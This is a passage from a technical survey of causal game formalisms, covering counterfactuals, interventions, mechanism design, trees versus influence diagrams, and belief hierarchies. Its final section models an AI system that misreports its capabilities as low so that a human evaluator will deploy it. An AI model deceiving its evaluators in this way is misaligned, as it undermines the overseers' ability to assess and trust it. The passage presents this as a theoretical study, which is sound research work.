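2. *Action.* Make the change. If it is a pre-policy intervention, also work out which policies the agents might adopt in response.
3. *Prediction.* Compute the outcome under the new policies, using the updated exogenous variables.

Let $\pi$ be an equilibrium of the actual game and $\pi'$ one of the changed game. For evidence $z$ and intervention $\mathcal I$, each permitted pair gives one answer to the question of how probable $x$ would have been:

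$$\int \Pr\nolimits^{\pi'}(x_{\mathcal I}\mid e)\,\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(e\mid z)\,de.$$

The full answer is the set of these values. (If the intervention is itself random, like a lottery, it needs an exogenous variable of its own, which the evidence doesn't affect.)

Suppose a worker did not go to university, and we want to know what their expected payoff would have been if somebody had sent them without the firm knowing. This is a post-policy intervention, so $\pi'$ is the same as $\pi$.

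If nobody studies, we can't infer anything about this worker's temperament from knowing that they didn't study. The calculation is then the same as for the secret order and gives $5a-3/2$.

If half the hard workers study, a non-graduate is hard-working with probability only 1/3. The firm would certainly have hired them with a degree, so their expected payoff would have been

$$\tfrac13(5-1)+\tfrac23(5-2)=\tfrac{10}3.$$

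If everybody studies, there are no such workers, so the evidence rules these equilibria out.

The full answer is again the interval from −3/2 to 7/2, which includes 10/3. Hammond and colleagues give only {7/2} and repeat it in the journal version. That value is right only if nobody studies and the firm would have been certain to hire a graduate. It leaves out the other hiring rules that fit the same equilibria, as well as the equilibrium in which half the hard workers study, although three quarters of workers in that equilibrium don't go to university. The error is in the worked example and doesn't affect the definition.

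These answers do not depend on how the modeller represents the firm's randomness, because the evidence contains nothing about the firm's decision.

More evidence can shrink the interval to a point. Suppose we also learn that the firm rejected this worker, who therefore got 0. In the equilibrium where nobody studies, the firm hires all non-graduates, so a rejection is impossible. That leaves only the equilibrium in which half the hard workers study. The rejection gives no further information about the worker's temperament, since the firm can't see it, so the answer is exactly 10/3.

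### Which policies carry over

After a pre-policy intervention, the agents' actual equilibrium may no longer exist, or there may be several equilibria. This problem does not arise in an ordinary structural causal model, because its functions stay the same unless the intervention replaces them. In a game, the analyst has to decide how much to infer from the agents' actual equilibrium about the one they would have been in.

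Hammond and colleagues describe two principles. The simplicity principle is to recompute every policy, so any equilibrium of the changed game is possible, whatever happened in the actual game. The closest possible world principle is to keep the decision rules that the intervention cannot affect and recompute the rest.

In the earlier example, a robot and a person can either take out the rubbish together or do something else separately. Suppose they collaborated yesterday, and a neighbour then saw that the rubbish was gone and threw a party. If the council had announced a fine for parties, the robot and the person would still have collaborated, because neither of them cares about parties.

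If we recompute every policy, though, all three of the household's equilibria become possible again. The probability that its two members would have collaborated is 1 if they are in the collaborative equilibrium, 0 if they are in the one where each acts separately, and 1/4 if they would have switched from certain collaboration to tossing coins, so the answer is {0, 1/4, 1}. Under the closest possible world principle, the answer is 1, because the fine affects only the neighbour's rule and the household keeps its rules. Even if the two had been tossing coins, the coins would have landed the same way.

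Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle in most of their paper because it is easier to apply and resembles earlier work on causal models with cycles. They acknowledge that it can discard information and give an algorithm for the other principle in an appendix.

Hammond and colleagues point out that a decision rule can be downstream of an intervention in the graph and still have the same best responses as before, so keeping only the rules that are not downstream would keep too few. Their algorithm groups decision rules that depend on one another in a cycle. It then works through the groups from upstream to downstream, and keeps a group's rules if the intervention leaves the set of rational responses unchanged.

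This works well for the household, but less well for a small change that affects the rules. Suppose a lazy worker has gone to university, which happens only if everybody studies, and we ask what this worker would have got if the ministry had announced a subsidy of 0.05 for every student. The natural answer is 3.05, because everybody was already studying and the subsidy makes studying slightly more attractive.

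Both principles give {3.05, 4.05, 5}. The worker's rule and the firm's rule form a cycle, and the subsidy slightly changes which hiring rules can support each equilibrium. Even the closest possible world principle therefore requires recomputing both rules, so the players can jump to an equilibrium in which lazy workers don't study. Lazy workers would get 4.05 if half the hard workers study and 5 if nobody does.

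The principle either keeps a set of rules exactly or doesn't keep it at all, and it doesn't define what would count as a slightly altered version of the same equilibrium. To get 3.05, the analyst has to make a further assumption, for example that players stay with an established custom as long as it remains an equilibrium. That is usually plausible for a small subsidy, but it is an assumption about how people reach equilibria and can't be derived from the payoffs.

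### Four basic operations

In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge build all interventions from four operations:

- replacing the distribution of an ordinary variable, possibly with new parents;
- replacing a mechanism, which means the probability table of a chance or utility variable or the rationality relation of a decision;
- adding an ordinary variable;
- removing an ordinary variable.

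The ministry's secret order is an example of the first operation, and its announced lottery is an example of the second. The first operation is listed only for convenience, since replacing a variable can also be done by removing it and adding a new one.

Mishra and colleagues prove that the list of four operations is sound and complete. They define an intervention as a function from one set of probability distributions, with one distribution for each rational outcome, to another such set. The list is sound because each operation is an intervention in this sense, and complete because any intervention is equivalent to some sequence of the four.

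The list is complete because an analyst can turn any game into any other by adding every variable of the new game, removing every variable of the old one, and attaching the new rationality relations. This proof doesn't help the analyst find a natural way to break down a particular reform, and it doesn't mean that the effects of every intervention can be worked out from data.

### Interventions that only some agents see

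Mishra and colleagues' larger addition concerns which agents know about a change. Hammond and colleagues' definitions cover changes that every agent can adapt to and changes that none can, but sometimes only some agents know about a change. For example, a worker may have another job offer the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas the worker doesn't know about.

Mishra and colleagues prove that an analyst can always arrange the changes in a sequence so that each agent's view of the game appears at some stage. If two agents know about different changes, the analyst makes the first agent's changes, undoes them, and then makes the second agent's. At each stage, the analyst solves the current game and fixes the policies of the agents who see that version. The order matters because forcing a variable to one value and then to another leaves it at the second. Solving a large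 game this way is generally intractable.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the other gets five years. If both betray, each gets two. A designer who wants more total jail time tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both stay silent.

Mutual silence is now an equilibrium of the game that Alice sees, as is mutual betrayal. Mishra and colleagues suppose that she chooses between silence and betrayal with equal probability, while Bob betrays as before. The expected total is then

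$$\tfrac12(5+0)+\tfrac12(2+2)=4.5$$

years, compared with 4 without the offer. An apparent reward has made the prisoners worse off.

This result depends on what Alice thinks Bob knows. If she knows that he hasn't heard about the offer, she expects him to betray her. She would then get five years by staying silent and two by betraying, so she betrays, and the total stays at four. Mishra and colleagues suggest arranging the deception either by changing the real payoffs and hiding this from Bob, or by showing Alice a change and then reversing it. In both cases, she has a reason to stay silent only if she thinks Bob has seen the same offer. A list of the changes each agent sees doesn't include what they believe about one another's lists.

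### Changing a game to get a result

Mechanism design is the study of how to set up a game so that self-interested agents produce a desired result. Mishra and colleagues distinguish requirements on the graph from requirements on the numbers.

A designer might require, for example, that the firm's best hiring rule not depend on the worker's policy. Ordering the firm to reject everyone would achieve this, but Mishra and colleagues consider it against the spirit of mechanism design, which leaves agents free to choose. Sending every worker to university also works if the firm knows about it, because education then does not depend on temperament.

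A third way is to hide education from the firm by removing the arrow from the worker's decision to the firm's. The firm then hires everyone, since half of workers are hard-working, and no worker has a reason to study. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives the worker 5 and the firm 1/2. The firm also gets 1/2 in every equilibrium of the original game, so it loses nothing by not seeing the worker's education, while the worker is guaranteed the best of the original payoffs.

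Mishra and colleagues propose measuring the robustness of a dependence between two mechanisms by the smallest number of ordinary variables someone would have to intervene on to break it under all possible payoffs. For the firm's dependence on the worker's policy, that number is one. They also call an intervention "incentive invariant" if it leaves every such dependence in place. Hiding education is not incentive invariant, because it breaks at least one.

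A numerical requirement might be that workers should be at least as likely to get a job in every equilibrium of the new game as in any equilibrium of the old one. Mishra and colleagues imagine moving the game to EffortVille, where everyone is hard-working. The firm then hires everyone it meets, so every worker gets a job. In the original game, the chance of a job is lowest when half the hard workers study:

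$$\tfrac14\times1+\tfrac34\times\tfrac45=\tfrac{17}{20}.$$

Mishra and colleagues give 9/10, the figure for hard workers alone. They also appear to have swapped the labels of the equilibria in EffortVille. The game's payoffs give workers there 5 if nobody studies and 4 if everybody does. Neither slip affects the conclusion that EffortVille meets the requirement and the original game doesn't. Mishra and colleagues concede that a government probably can't change people's temperaments, and that taxes and rewards are more realistic.

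### Commitment

An agent can sometimes gain by giving up its freedom to choose. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with a game from Letchford and Conitzer, in which a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right without seeing the leader's action. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
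| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and goes left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower goes right, and the leader gets 3. The follower gains too, getting 2 instead of 1.

On the graph, the leader's commitment is an intervention on its decision rule. It removes the arrows into that rule, so the leader no longer responds to the follower, but keeps the arrow from the leader's rule to the follower's. Commitment works only through that arrow. If the leader secretly binds itself to bottom, the follower still expects top and goes left. Mishra and colleagues say that the leader then gets 2, but the payoff in the table is 1, so a secret commitment is worse for the leader than no commitment.

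The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If it plays top with probability $p$, the follower expects $p$ from going left and $2(1-p)$ from going right. The follower is therefore willing to go right as long as $p$ is at most 2/3, and the leader's expected payoff is then

$$4p+3(1-p)=3+p.$$

A commitment to toss a fair coin is worth 3.5 to the leader. The best commitment is $p=2/3$, which is worth 11/3 if the follower, who is then indifferent, breaks the tie in the leader's favour. A cautious leader would choose a slightly smaller $p$, which reduces the leader's payoff very little and makes the follower strictly prefer to go right.

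## Choosing between formalisms

A game theorist would probably draw the game between the leader and the follower as a tree, also called an extensive-form game. The tree starts from a single point and branches at every move, and its leaves list the payoffs. An information set groups the decision points that a player cannot tell apart. If the follower does not see the leader's action, the follower's two decision points are in the same information set.

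When people call one formalism "more expressive" than another, they may mean any of four things:

- It represents games that the other can't.
- It supports more equilibrium concepts.
- It describes the same game in less space.
- It answers more causal questions.

A formalism can do well on one of these and badly on another. Trees and influence diagrams represent nearly the same games and give the same Nash equilibria, but they can differ enormously in size and in the causal questions they can be used to answer.

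### Turning a diagram into a tree

Hammond and colleagues compare trees and diagrams using a game between two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils an order quickly or slowly. It breaks something with probability 1/3 if it moves quickly, and never if it moves slowly. Robot two sees the speed but not the breakage, and decides whether to patrol. If it patrols, it repairs anything broken but obstructs robot one with probability 1/2. Robot one gets 5 for a quick delivery or 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 if it breaks something. Robot two gets 6 if everything ends up in good repair, and loses 1 if it patrols.

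| Robot one | Robot two | Payoff to robot one | Payoff to robot two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Patrols | 2 | 5 |
| Quick | Does not patrol | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | Patrols | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | Does not patrol | 2 | 6 |

(The first row assumes that an obstructed robot gets 0 even if it has broken something.)

In the diagram, speed has arrows to breakage, to robot two's decision and to robot one's payoff. Breakage and patrolling each have arrows to both payoffs. The conversion to a tree, which builds on a method of Koller and Milch, has five steps:

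1. Put the variables in an order in which each comes after its parents.
2. Branch on each variable in turn, so that every path gives a value to every variable.
3. At a chance variable, take the probabilities from its table, using the values already on the path, and drop any branch with probability 0.
4. Put two points for the same decision in one information set exactly when their paths agree on everything the agent observes.
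5. At each leaf, write each agent's expected total utility given the values on the path.

One possible order for the variables in the robot example is speed, breakage, patrol. Three variables with two values each would give eight leaves, but slow robots never break anything, so six remain. Another valid order is speed, patrol, breakage, so one diagram can produce several trees. An analyst who wants only the equilibria can branch on just the decisions and their parents and average over the other variables. The resulting tree has four leaves, one for each row of the table.

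Each two-valued variable can double the size of a full tree. Ten separate copies of the job-market game have 30 such variables, so the tree has $2^{30}$ leaves, more than a billion. Averaging doesn't make the tree smaller, because every variable is a decision or a parent of one. The diagram needs 13 numbers per copy (one probability, eight payoffs for the worker and four for the firm), or 130 in all.

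Hammond and colleagues say that a diagram never needs to be bigger than the game tree, but this assumes that the modeller stores the diagram's probabilities and payoffs as small trees instead of tables. If 20 players take turns and each can end the game, the game tree has only 21 leaves, while a payoff table with a row for every combination of the 20 decisions has more than a million rows.

### Equilibria of the robots' game

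In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols whatever it sees. Robot one gets 2 and would get 1 by slowing down. But if robot one did slow down, robot two would get 5 by patrolling and 6 by not patrolling, so its threat to patrol is not credible.

Subgame perfection rules this out. A subgame consists of a point in the tree and everything after it, provided that this does not split an information set. The robots' tree has one subgame after a quick move and another after a slow one, and robot two's best response is to patrol in the first and not in the second. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so it moves quickly in one subgame-perfect equilibrium and slowly in another.

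Trembling-hand perfection removes the slow one. It requires an equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria in games where every player takes every action with at least some small probability. Suppose robot two mistakenly fails to patrol after a quick move with probability $\varepsilon$, and mistakenly patrols after a slow one with probability $\varepsilon'$. Robot one then expects

$$2(1-\varepsilon)+4\varepsilon=2+2\varepsilon$$

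from moving quickly and $2-\varepsilon'$ from moving slowly, so it moves quickly. Robot two gets 5 in this equilibrium, although it would get 6 if robot one moved slowly. Robot one's payoff in the limit is 2 either way, so the refinement settles robot two's payoff by the effect of mistakes that almost never happen.

Hammond and colleagues prove that conversion mostly preserves these concepts. They call a tree and a diagram equivalent if each agent's strategies in one match its policies in the other and matching choices give every agent the same expected payoffs. Both conversion procedures produce equivalent games.

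| Equilibrium | Carries over from diagram to tree | Carries over from tree to diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes |
| Subgame perfect | Yes | Not always |
| Trembling-hand perfect | Yes | Yes |

The result for Nash equilibria follows from the matching payoffs. For trembling-hand perfection, the proof imposes the same minimum probabilities at matching decisions. For subgame perfection, it shows that every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, with payoffs that differ by at most a constant. The diagram may have more subgames, which would make its version of subgame perfection stricter.

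### Subgames that only the diagram has

If a subgame of a diagram contains a decision, it must also contain every variable whose mechanism is strategically relevant to that decision's rule. It must also contain every variable on a directed path between two of its variables. The analyst fixes the variables outside the subgame at values that could occur under some policies.

Suppose the firm in the job-market game has a vacancy for which only education matters. It gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring a non-graduate and gets 0 by rejecting anyone. The worker's payoffs stay the same.

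The tree has the same shape as before and no proper subgames (subgames smaller than the whole game). The firm's information set for graduates contains a hard-working graduate on one branch and a lazy one on another, so any smaller subtree that included one of them would split the set.

In the diagram, the firm's payoff no longer has an arrow from temperament. Once the firm has seen the worker's education, nothing else about the worker matters to it. The firm's decision and payoff therefore form one subgame if the worker went to university and another if the worker did not. Larger subgames leave out only temperament, so the analyst can also solve the game separately for hard-working and lazy workers.

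These subgames affect the prediction. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm rejects everybody and nobody studies, so everyone gets 0. This equilibrium is subgame perfect in the tree, because the tree has no proper subgames, but not in the diagram, where a firm that met a graduate would gain 3 by hiring. In the diagram's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, everybody studies and the firm hires exactly the graduates, which gives the worker 7/2 on average and the firm 3.

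Trembling-hand perfection can also rule out the bad equilibrium in the tree, because it assumes that a few workers study by mistake, in which case the firm does best to hire them. More equilibrium refinements are available for trees than for causal games. Hammond and colleagues leave two standard ones for causal games, perfect Bayesian and sequential equilibrium, to future work, and recommend trees to anyone who needs more exotic concepts.

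Extra subgames also reduce computation. Hammond and colleagues tested a game in which all players simultaneously show heads or tails. The first player gets 1 if everybody shows heads and 0 otherwise. The others play matching pennies in pairs, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The tree has no proper subgames, so a solver has to treat all the players together. In the diagram, each pair is a subgame. The solver can first find that both players in each pair should choose heads or tails with equal probability, and then that the first player should show heads. With nine players, solving the tree took about a thousand times as long as solving the diagram. Hammond and colleagues designed this game to have many subgames in the diagram, and they expect similar solving times when neither representation has proper subgames.

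### Turning a tree into a diagram

In the job-market tree, a hard worker and a lazy one choose at different nodes. The modeller knows that both are choosing whether to go to university, but the tree does not record this.

To convert the tree, the modeller therefore groups its points into intervention sets, each of which will become one variable. An intervention set consists of chance points, one player's information sets, or leaves. It must meet three conditions:

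- Every point in it has the same number of branches.
- No path passes through it more than once.
- Every path to it passes through the same earlier intervention sets.

The worker's two points form one intervention set and the firm's two information sets form another. The procedure merges each set into a variable and draws arrows to it from everything earlier on the paths. It then removes the arrows into each decision from variables the agent does not observe, and splits each leaf into a separate utility for each agent.

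Converting a game tree this way produces a unique diagram for given intervention sets, but the diagram can have unnecessary arrows. In the version where only education matters to the firm, there is still an arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff. That arrow makes the worker's rule relevant to the firm's again, so the extra subgames disappear. Only the tree's payoffs show that the arrow is unnecessary, so an analyst has to check them and delete the arrow to recover the subgames.

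Hammond and colleagues' third condition seems stricter than they intended. They say that a modeller who doesn't know which points belong together can put each in its own set. Taken literally, the condition rules this out even in the job-market game, because the firm's information set for graduates follows the hard worker's point on one path and the lazy worker's point on another. Yet a diagram with four separate decisions can represent that game.

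The second condition excludes the absent-minded driver, whose two junctions are in the same information set and on the same path. A tree can represent this driver directly, but a diagram needs two decision variables and an extra requirement that both use the same decision rule.

Trees also suit games in which earlier moves determine which later choices exist. Suppose a worker decides whether to apply for a job. If the worker applies, an interview goes well or badly, and the firm then decides whether to hire. The tree has five leaves, one of which directly follows the decision not to apply.

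In the diagram, every variable needs a value in every case, so the interview gets a third value, "none". The firm observes the application and the interview, which gives $2\times3=6$ contexts. The firm makes a real hiring decision in only two of these. Three are impossible, such as a good interview without an application. In the sixth, nobody has applied and the firm's choice affects nothing. In contexts that match no path, the conversion procedure gives chance variables a null value and utilities a value of 0. The definition of equivalence ignores differences between policies in impossible contexts, so these values do not affect the equilibria. But Hammond and colleagues admit that a reader can't easily see from the diagram that some games end early.

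A second disadvantage they admit concerns the order of moves. Suppose two shops set prices, a coin toss decides which announces first, and the other sees that price before choosing. The tree has the shops in one order after heads and in the other after tails. A diagram would need an arrow from each price to the other, which makes a cycle. The modeller can avoid this with four decisions, one for each shop when it goes first and one for each when it goes second, but only two of them are used in any play.

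### Asking causal questions of a tree

An analyst can intervene on a tree by replacing the probabilities at a point, or at every point in an intervention set. As in a causal game, the intervention can be pre-policy or post-policy. The answers are right only if the tree is causal in the same sense as a causal Bayesian network.

A game tree fixes the order of moves, which limits the interventions it can represent, because the new probabilities at a point can depend only on earlier moves. Suppose the warehouse installs a sensor that tells robot two about breakages. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from breakage to patrolling. Robot two then patrols only when something is broken. When robot one moves quickly, its expected payoff is $\frac23\times5+\frac13\times1=\frac{11}3$, and robot two's is $\frac23\times6+\frac13\times5=\frac{17}3$. Both do better than in the trembling-hand equilibrium.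 If the tree has the order speed, breakage, patrol, an analyst can represent the sensor by splitting an information set. If the order is speed, patrol, breakage, robot two moves before there is anything to detect, so the analyst would have to build a different tree.

Order matters even more for counterfactuals. Hammond and colleagues adapt Genewein and colleagues' (2020) procedure for trees of chance events. The procedure uses the evidence to update the probabilities of moves before the intervention, and restores the original probabilities for moves after it.

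Suppose robot one moved quickly, something broke and robot two patrolled. Would something have broken if robot two had not patrolled? The answer should be yes, because patrols repair breakages but do not prevent them. However, the same diagram can produce two trees that give different answers. If breakage comes before patrolling in the tree, the procedure keeps the breakage and gives a probability of 1. If patrolling comes first, the procedure resamples whether something breaks and gives 1/3.

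The modeller can use the same solution as structural causal games, which is to put all the randomness at the top of the tree as exogenous chance moves and have players choose deterministic strategies that may depend on it. Evidence then updates the probabilities of those chance moves, which come before any intervention. This makes the tree even larger, and the modeller still has to decide how each agent's randomness works.

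Some questions, such as how the interview went for a worker who never applied, have no answer in a tree because the variable they ask about has no value on some paths. Trees also have no arrows between decision rules, so after an announced change an analyst cannot use the tree to find which rules could stay the same, and in general has to solve the whole game again.

### Settable systems

Hammond and colleagues consider settable systems, which White and Chalak introduced in 2009, the closest earlier approach to causal games. A settable system splits each variable that someone could intervene on into a response, which is the output of the variable's own function, and a setting, which is the value that other functions take as input.

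Suppose each of two producers wants to make 12 units minus half of what the other makes. If both settings are 8, both responses are 8, so the producers are in equilibrium. If a regulator sets the second producer's output at 6, the first responds with 9. The second producer's response is then $12-4.5=7.5$, although its setting remains 6. The model therefore records what the second producer would choose as well as what it has to do. (Causal normal form games separate an inclination from an action in a similar way.)

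Settable systems also include the procedures agents use to choose actions and to reach one equilibrium out of several. For a firm's hiring software, a settable system could include the training data and the learning algorithm, and could be used to predict what would happen if the firm trained the software on half as many records. In a causal game, by contrast, a rationality relation specifies which hiring rules the firm might adopt but not how it finds one. Hammond and colleagues accept that settable systems may be better for studying an optimisation or learning process. They also warn that cycles in causal games represent equilibria between agents, so causal games may not suit arbitrary dynamical systems or simultaneous equations.

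Hammond and colleagues say that settable systems do not capture multiple equilibria, whereas Dadgostari and Nazemi say that they allow several fixed points. These claims may be compatible, because a system of equations can have several solutions even if the modeller must specify a procedure that selects one. The settable system's answer would then describe only the selected solution, while a causal game gives a set of answers covering every equilibrium.

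### Matching the formalism to the question

The table compares the main formalisms in the four senses of "expressive".

| Formalism | Games | Equilibrium concepts | Size | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game tree | Finite games, including those whose later moves or order vary | Widest range | Can grow exponentially with the number of variables | Some interventions; counterfactuals may depend on the order |
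| Multi-agent influence diagram | Nearly the same games, sometimes with filler contexts | Nash, subgame perfect, trembling-hand | Often exponentially smaller than the tree | Predictions, and effects of changing a decision rule |
| Causal game | As above | As above | As above | Also interventions on any variable |
| Structural causal game | As above | As above | Adds exogenous variables | Also counterfactuals |
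| Causal normal form game | Games in which agents have natural inclinations | Nash, after agents choose which rules to consider | Payoffs for every combination of rules | All three levels, with unspecified hidden causes |
| Settable system | Agents whose optimising or learning procedures are known | Depends on the procedures | Includes the procedures | Interventions, including on learning |
| Equilibrium Causal Game | Games with feedback between actions | Nash, correlated or quantal response, with a selection rule | Equations for the actions | Interventions on actions, payoffs, players or the selection rule |
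| Network of influence diagrams | Games that agents understand differently | A version of Nash | Several linked diagrams | None built in |

A modeller should use the simplest formalism that can answer the question. If the question is only which equilibria exist, a tree is best for a short game whose moves vary from path to path, and an influence diagram is best for a game with many variables and few dependencies. A question about a reform requires a causal game, because the arrows must be causal. Hammond and colleagues advise using a structural causal game only for questions that need one, such as counterfactual questions, because it requires more knowledge of how each variable gets its value.

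The other formalisms suit narrower cases. Causal normal form games suit an analyst who has records of instinctive behaviour but no theory of its hidden causes. Settable systems suit an analyst who knows the agents' algorithms and wants to change them. Equilibrium Causal Games suit an analyst who can justify a rule for selecting equilibria. Networks of influence diagrams are for agents who have different models of the game.

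A modeller can also use two formalisms for one game. PyCID, a software library by Hammond and colleagues, can convert an influence diagram into the smaller kind of tree, which the modeller can then solve with Gambit, a standard program for game trees. The original diagram is still needed for causal questions, because the smaller tree leaves out variables such as breakage.

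## Modelling agents who disagree about the game

In a causal game, all the agents know the same diagram, probabilities and payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on without end. Real agents often disagree about the situation they are in. Suppose half of workers are hard-working and the workers assume that everyone knows this, but the firm believes that only a quarter are, and knows what the workers think. The workers then follow an equilibrium of the original job-market game, and the firm uses its own lower estimate to choose its best response to their rule.

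The firm still hires an applicant only if the probability that the applicant is hard-working is at least 1/3. If nobody studies, it puts that probability at 1/4 and rejects everyone. If half the hard workers study, it thinks a non-graduate is hard-working with probability

$$\frac{1/8}{1/8+3/4}=\frac17,$$

so it hires only graduates.

| Workers' rule | What workers expect the firm to do | What it does | Payoff workers expect | Payoff they get |
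|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | Hire everyone | Rejects everyone | 5 | 0 |
| Half the hard workers study | Hire graduates and 4/5 of non-graduates | Hires only graduates | 4 | 1 |
| Everybody studies | Hire everyone | Rejects everyone | 7/2 | −3/2 |

The behaviour in the last two rows is not an equilibrium under either estimate. The firm loses too, because when nobody studies, it gets −1/2 per applicant by rejecting and would get 1/2 by hiring.

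The outcome is different if the workers know the firm's estimate. Each worker knows their own temperament, so their estimate of the share doesn't affect their best choice. They only need to predict what the firm will do. The equilibria are then the same as if everyone believed the share was 1/4. A model of disagreement therefore has to include what agents believe about one another's beliefs.

### Types and the common prior

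The economist John Harsanyi proposed the standard repair in the late 1960s. Each agent gets a chance variable called its type, which contains all its private information about payoffs and beliefs. Nature draws the types from a distribution that every agent knows, called the common prior. Each agent sees only its own type $t^i$ and works out the probabilities of the others' types, $t^{-i}$, by conditioning:

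$$P(t^{-i}\mid t^i)=\frac{P(t^i,t^{-i})}{P(t^i)}.$$

The result is a Bayesian game, which an ordinary influence diagram can represent.

For example, suppose three quarters of workers in good districts are hard-working, compared with one quarter in poor districts. The two kinds of district are equally common, and only the firm knows which kind it is in. If nobody studies, the firm hires everyone in a good district and no one in a poor one. A hard worker thinks the district is good with probability 3/4 and a lazy worker with probability 1/4, so they expect payoffs of 15/4 and 5/4 respectively. Nobody studying is an equilibrium if the firm would treat graduates in the same way. A firm in a poor district is more pessimistic than its applicants only because it has more information. On average, workers expect to be hired with probability 1/2, which matches the actual hiring rate.

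A common prior cannot represent the workers in the first example, who are certain that the firm is not pessimistic. If the prior gives a pessimistic firm a positive probability, workers who have learned nothing about the firm must give it a positive probability too. A common prior also cannot represent open disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if agents have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

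We can avoid this by changing the payoffs. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, cite a result by Roger Myerson that any finite game with inconsistent beliefs can be converted into one with consistent beliefs and the same expected utilities. In the job market, we can give the firm the workers' estimate of 1/2 if we halve its payoffs from hard workers and multiply its payoffs from lazy ones by 3/2. Hiring a hard worker is then worth 1.5 instead of 3, but it contributes the same amount to the firm's expected payoff, since $\frac12\times1.5=\frac14\times3$. Every hiring rule has the same expected payoff as before.

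The converted game gives the right equilibria but can give wrong answers about interventions. For example, showing the real firm an accurate count of hard workers would make it start hiring non-graduates. The firm in the converted game already believes that count, so it would keep rejecting them.

### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams keep beliefs separate from payoffs. Each network is a directed graph, possibly with cycles, whose nodes are multi-agent influence diagrams called blocks. Each block represents one view of the game. For each decision $D$ in a block and each agent $\beta$, a chance variable $\text{Mod}[\beta,D]$ gives the block that $\beta$ thinks the decision maker is using to choose $D$.

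The job market needs two blocks, one with a share of 1/4 and one with a share of 1/2. The firm uses the first block, in which it models the workers as using the second. In the second block, everyone models everyone else as using it too. If the firm were unsure whether workers shared its pessimism, it could divide its probability between the two blocks.

An agent may also model itself as using another block, which is how these networks represent some kinds of irrationality. Suppose a hiring manager concludes that non-graduates are worth hiring, but has a 30% chance of following an old habit of rejecting them. The manager's best-response strategy is to hire them, but the "actually played" strategy is to hire them with probability 0.7, and the workers respond to this second strategy. An equilibrium of the network specifies both strategies for every decision.

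To find an equilibrium, the modeller converts the network into a single influence diagram. Each variable that comes after a decision gets a separate copy for each agent, because the agents may expect different consequences. The Mod variables determine which block's prediction an agent uses. With $k$ blocks and $n$ agents, the converted diagram is at most $kn$ times as large as a single block. Its Nash equilibria give the equilibria of the network.

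Any Bayesian game can be written as a network whose size grows linearly with the size of the game, but converting a network into a Bayesian game can increase its size exponentially. With ten agents who each have two types and two actions, a fully written-out Bayesian game needs a distribution over the $2^9=512$ combinations of the others' types for each of the 20 types, or 10,220 independent probabilities in total. It also needs a payoff for each agent in all $2^{20}$ combinations of types and actions. A network can be much smaller if each type and payoff depends on only a few variables.

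### Beliefs about beliefs

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe Gal and Pfeffer's networks as assuming a common prior, although Gal and Pfeffer explicitly relax that assumption. Their own model, the incomplete-information influence diagram, drops it from the start. It consists of a set of agents, a set $\mathbf S$ of subjective models and one model $S^*\in\mathbf S$ that is correct. Each subjective model $S$ contains an influence diagram and, for each agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over the models in $\mathbf S$. A coherence condition requires agents to know their own beliefs:

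$$P_i^S\left(\{S'\in\mathbf S: P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\right)=1.$$

Three models are enough for the job market.

| Model | Share of hard workers | Firm is certain of | Worker is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S^*$ | 1/2 | $S^F$ | $S^W$ |
| $S^F$ | 1/4 | $S^F$ | $S^W$ |
| $S^W$ | 1/2 | $S^W$ | $S^W$ |

One can follow these entries as far as one likes, for example to find out what the firm thinks the worker thinks the firm thinks. For the beliefs to come from a common prior $p$, every agent's beliefs would have to satisfy

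$$p(S')=\sum_{S\in\mathbf S}P_i^S(S')\,p(S).$$

The worker gives $S^*$ and $S^F$ a probability of 0 in every model, so $p$ must too. The only common prior therefore rules out the real situation. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook in which Maschler, Solan and Zamir state that belief systems with a common prior form a set of measure zero, though most of the literature assumes a common prior.

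Foxabbott and colleagues prove that these models are equivalent to game trees with incomplete information. A Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies exists if there are finitely many models, each variable takes finitely many values, and every diagram has perfect recall. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given that agent's beliefs.

But the agents need not expect one another to be rational. The firm described by $S^W$ exists only in the workers' minds, so its behaviour has no effect on the real firm's expected payoff and can be anything. The workers could expect this imaginary firm to reject everyone, even though they think it would do better by hiring. (This requires a firm's rule to depend on its beliefs as well as on what it observes. The equivalent game trees allow this, but the definition of a policy for the diagrams does not.)

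Foxabbott and colleagues' main example is a test of an AI system. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and reports either high or low. A human evaluator, who can see the true level, gains 1 by deploying an honest system and loses 5 by deploying a dishonest one. The system wrongly believes that the evaluator sees only the report and that the evaluator wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. The system gains 1 if deployed and loses 1 if not, so it always reports low capabilities and expects to be deployed. The evaluator deploys it only when the report is true, so the system's average payoff is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. It would have averaged 1 by reporting honestly. The two players' behaviour is not an equilibrium of either the real game or the game the system thinks it is playing.

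Foxabbott and colleagues predict such behaviour using belief hierarchies that stop at a finite depth. At the bottom level, an agent treats the others' policies as fixed and finds its own best policy. The analyst inserts this policy one level up, where another agent responds to it, and repeats the process up to the real game.

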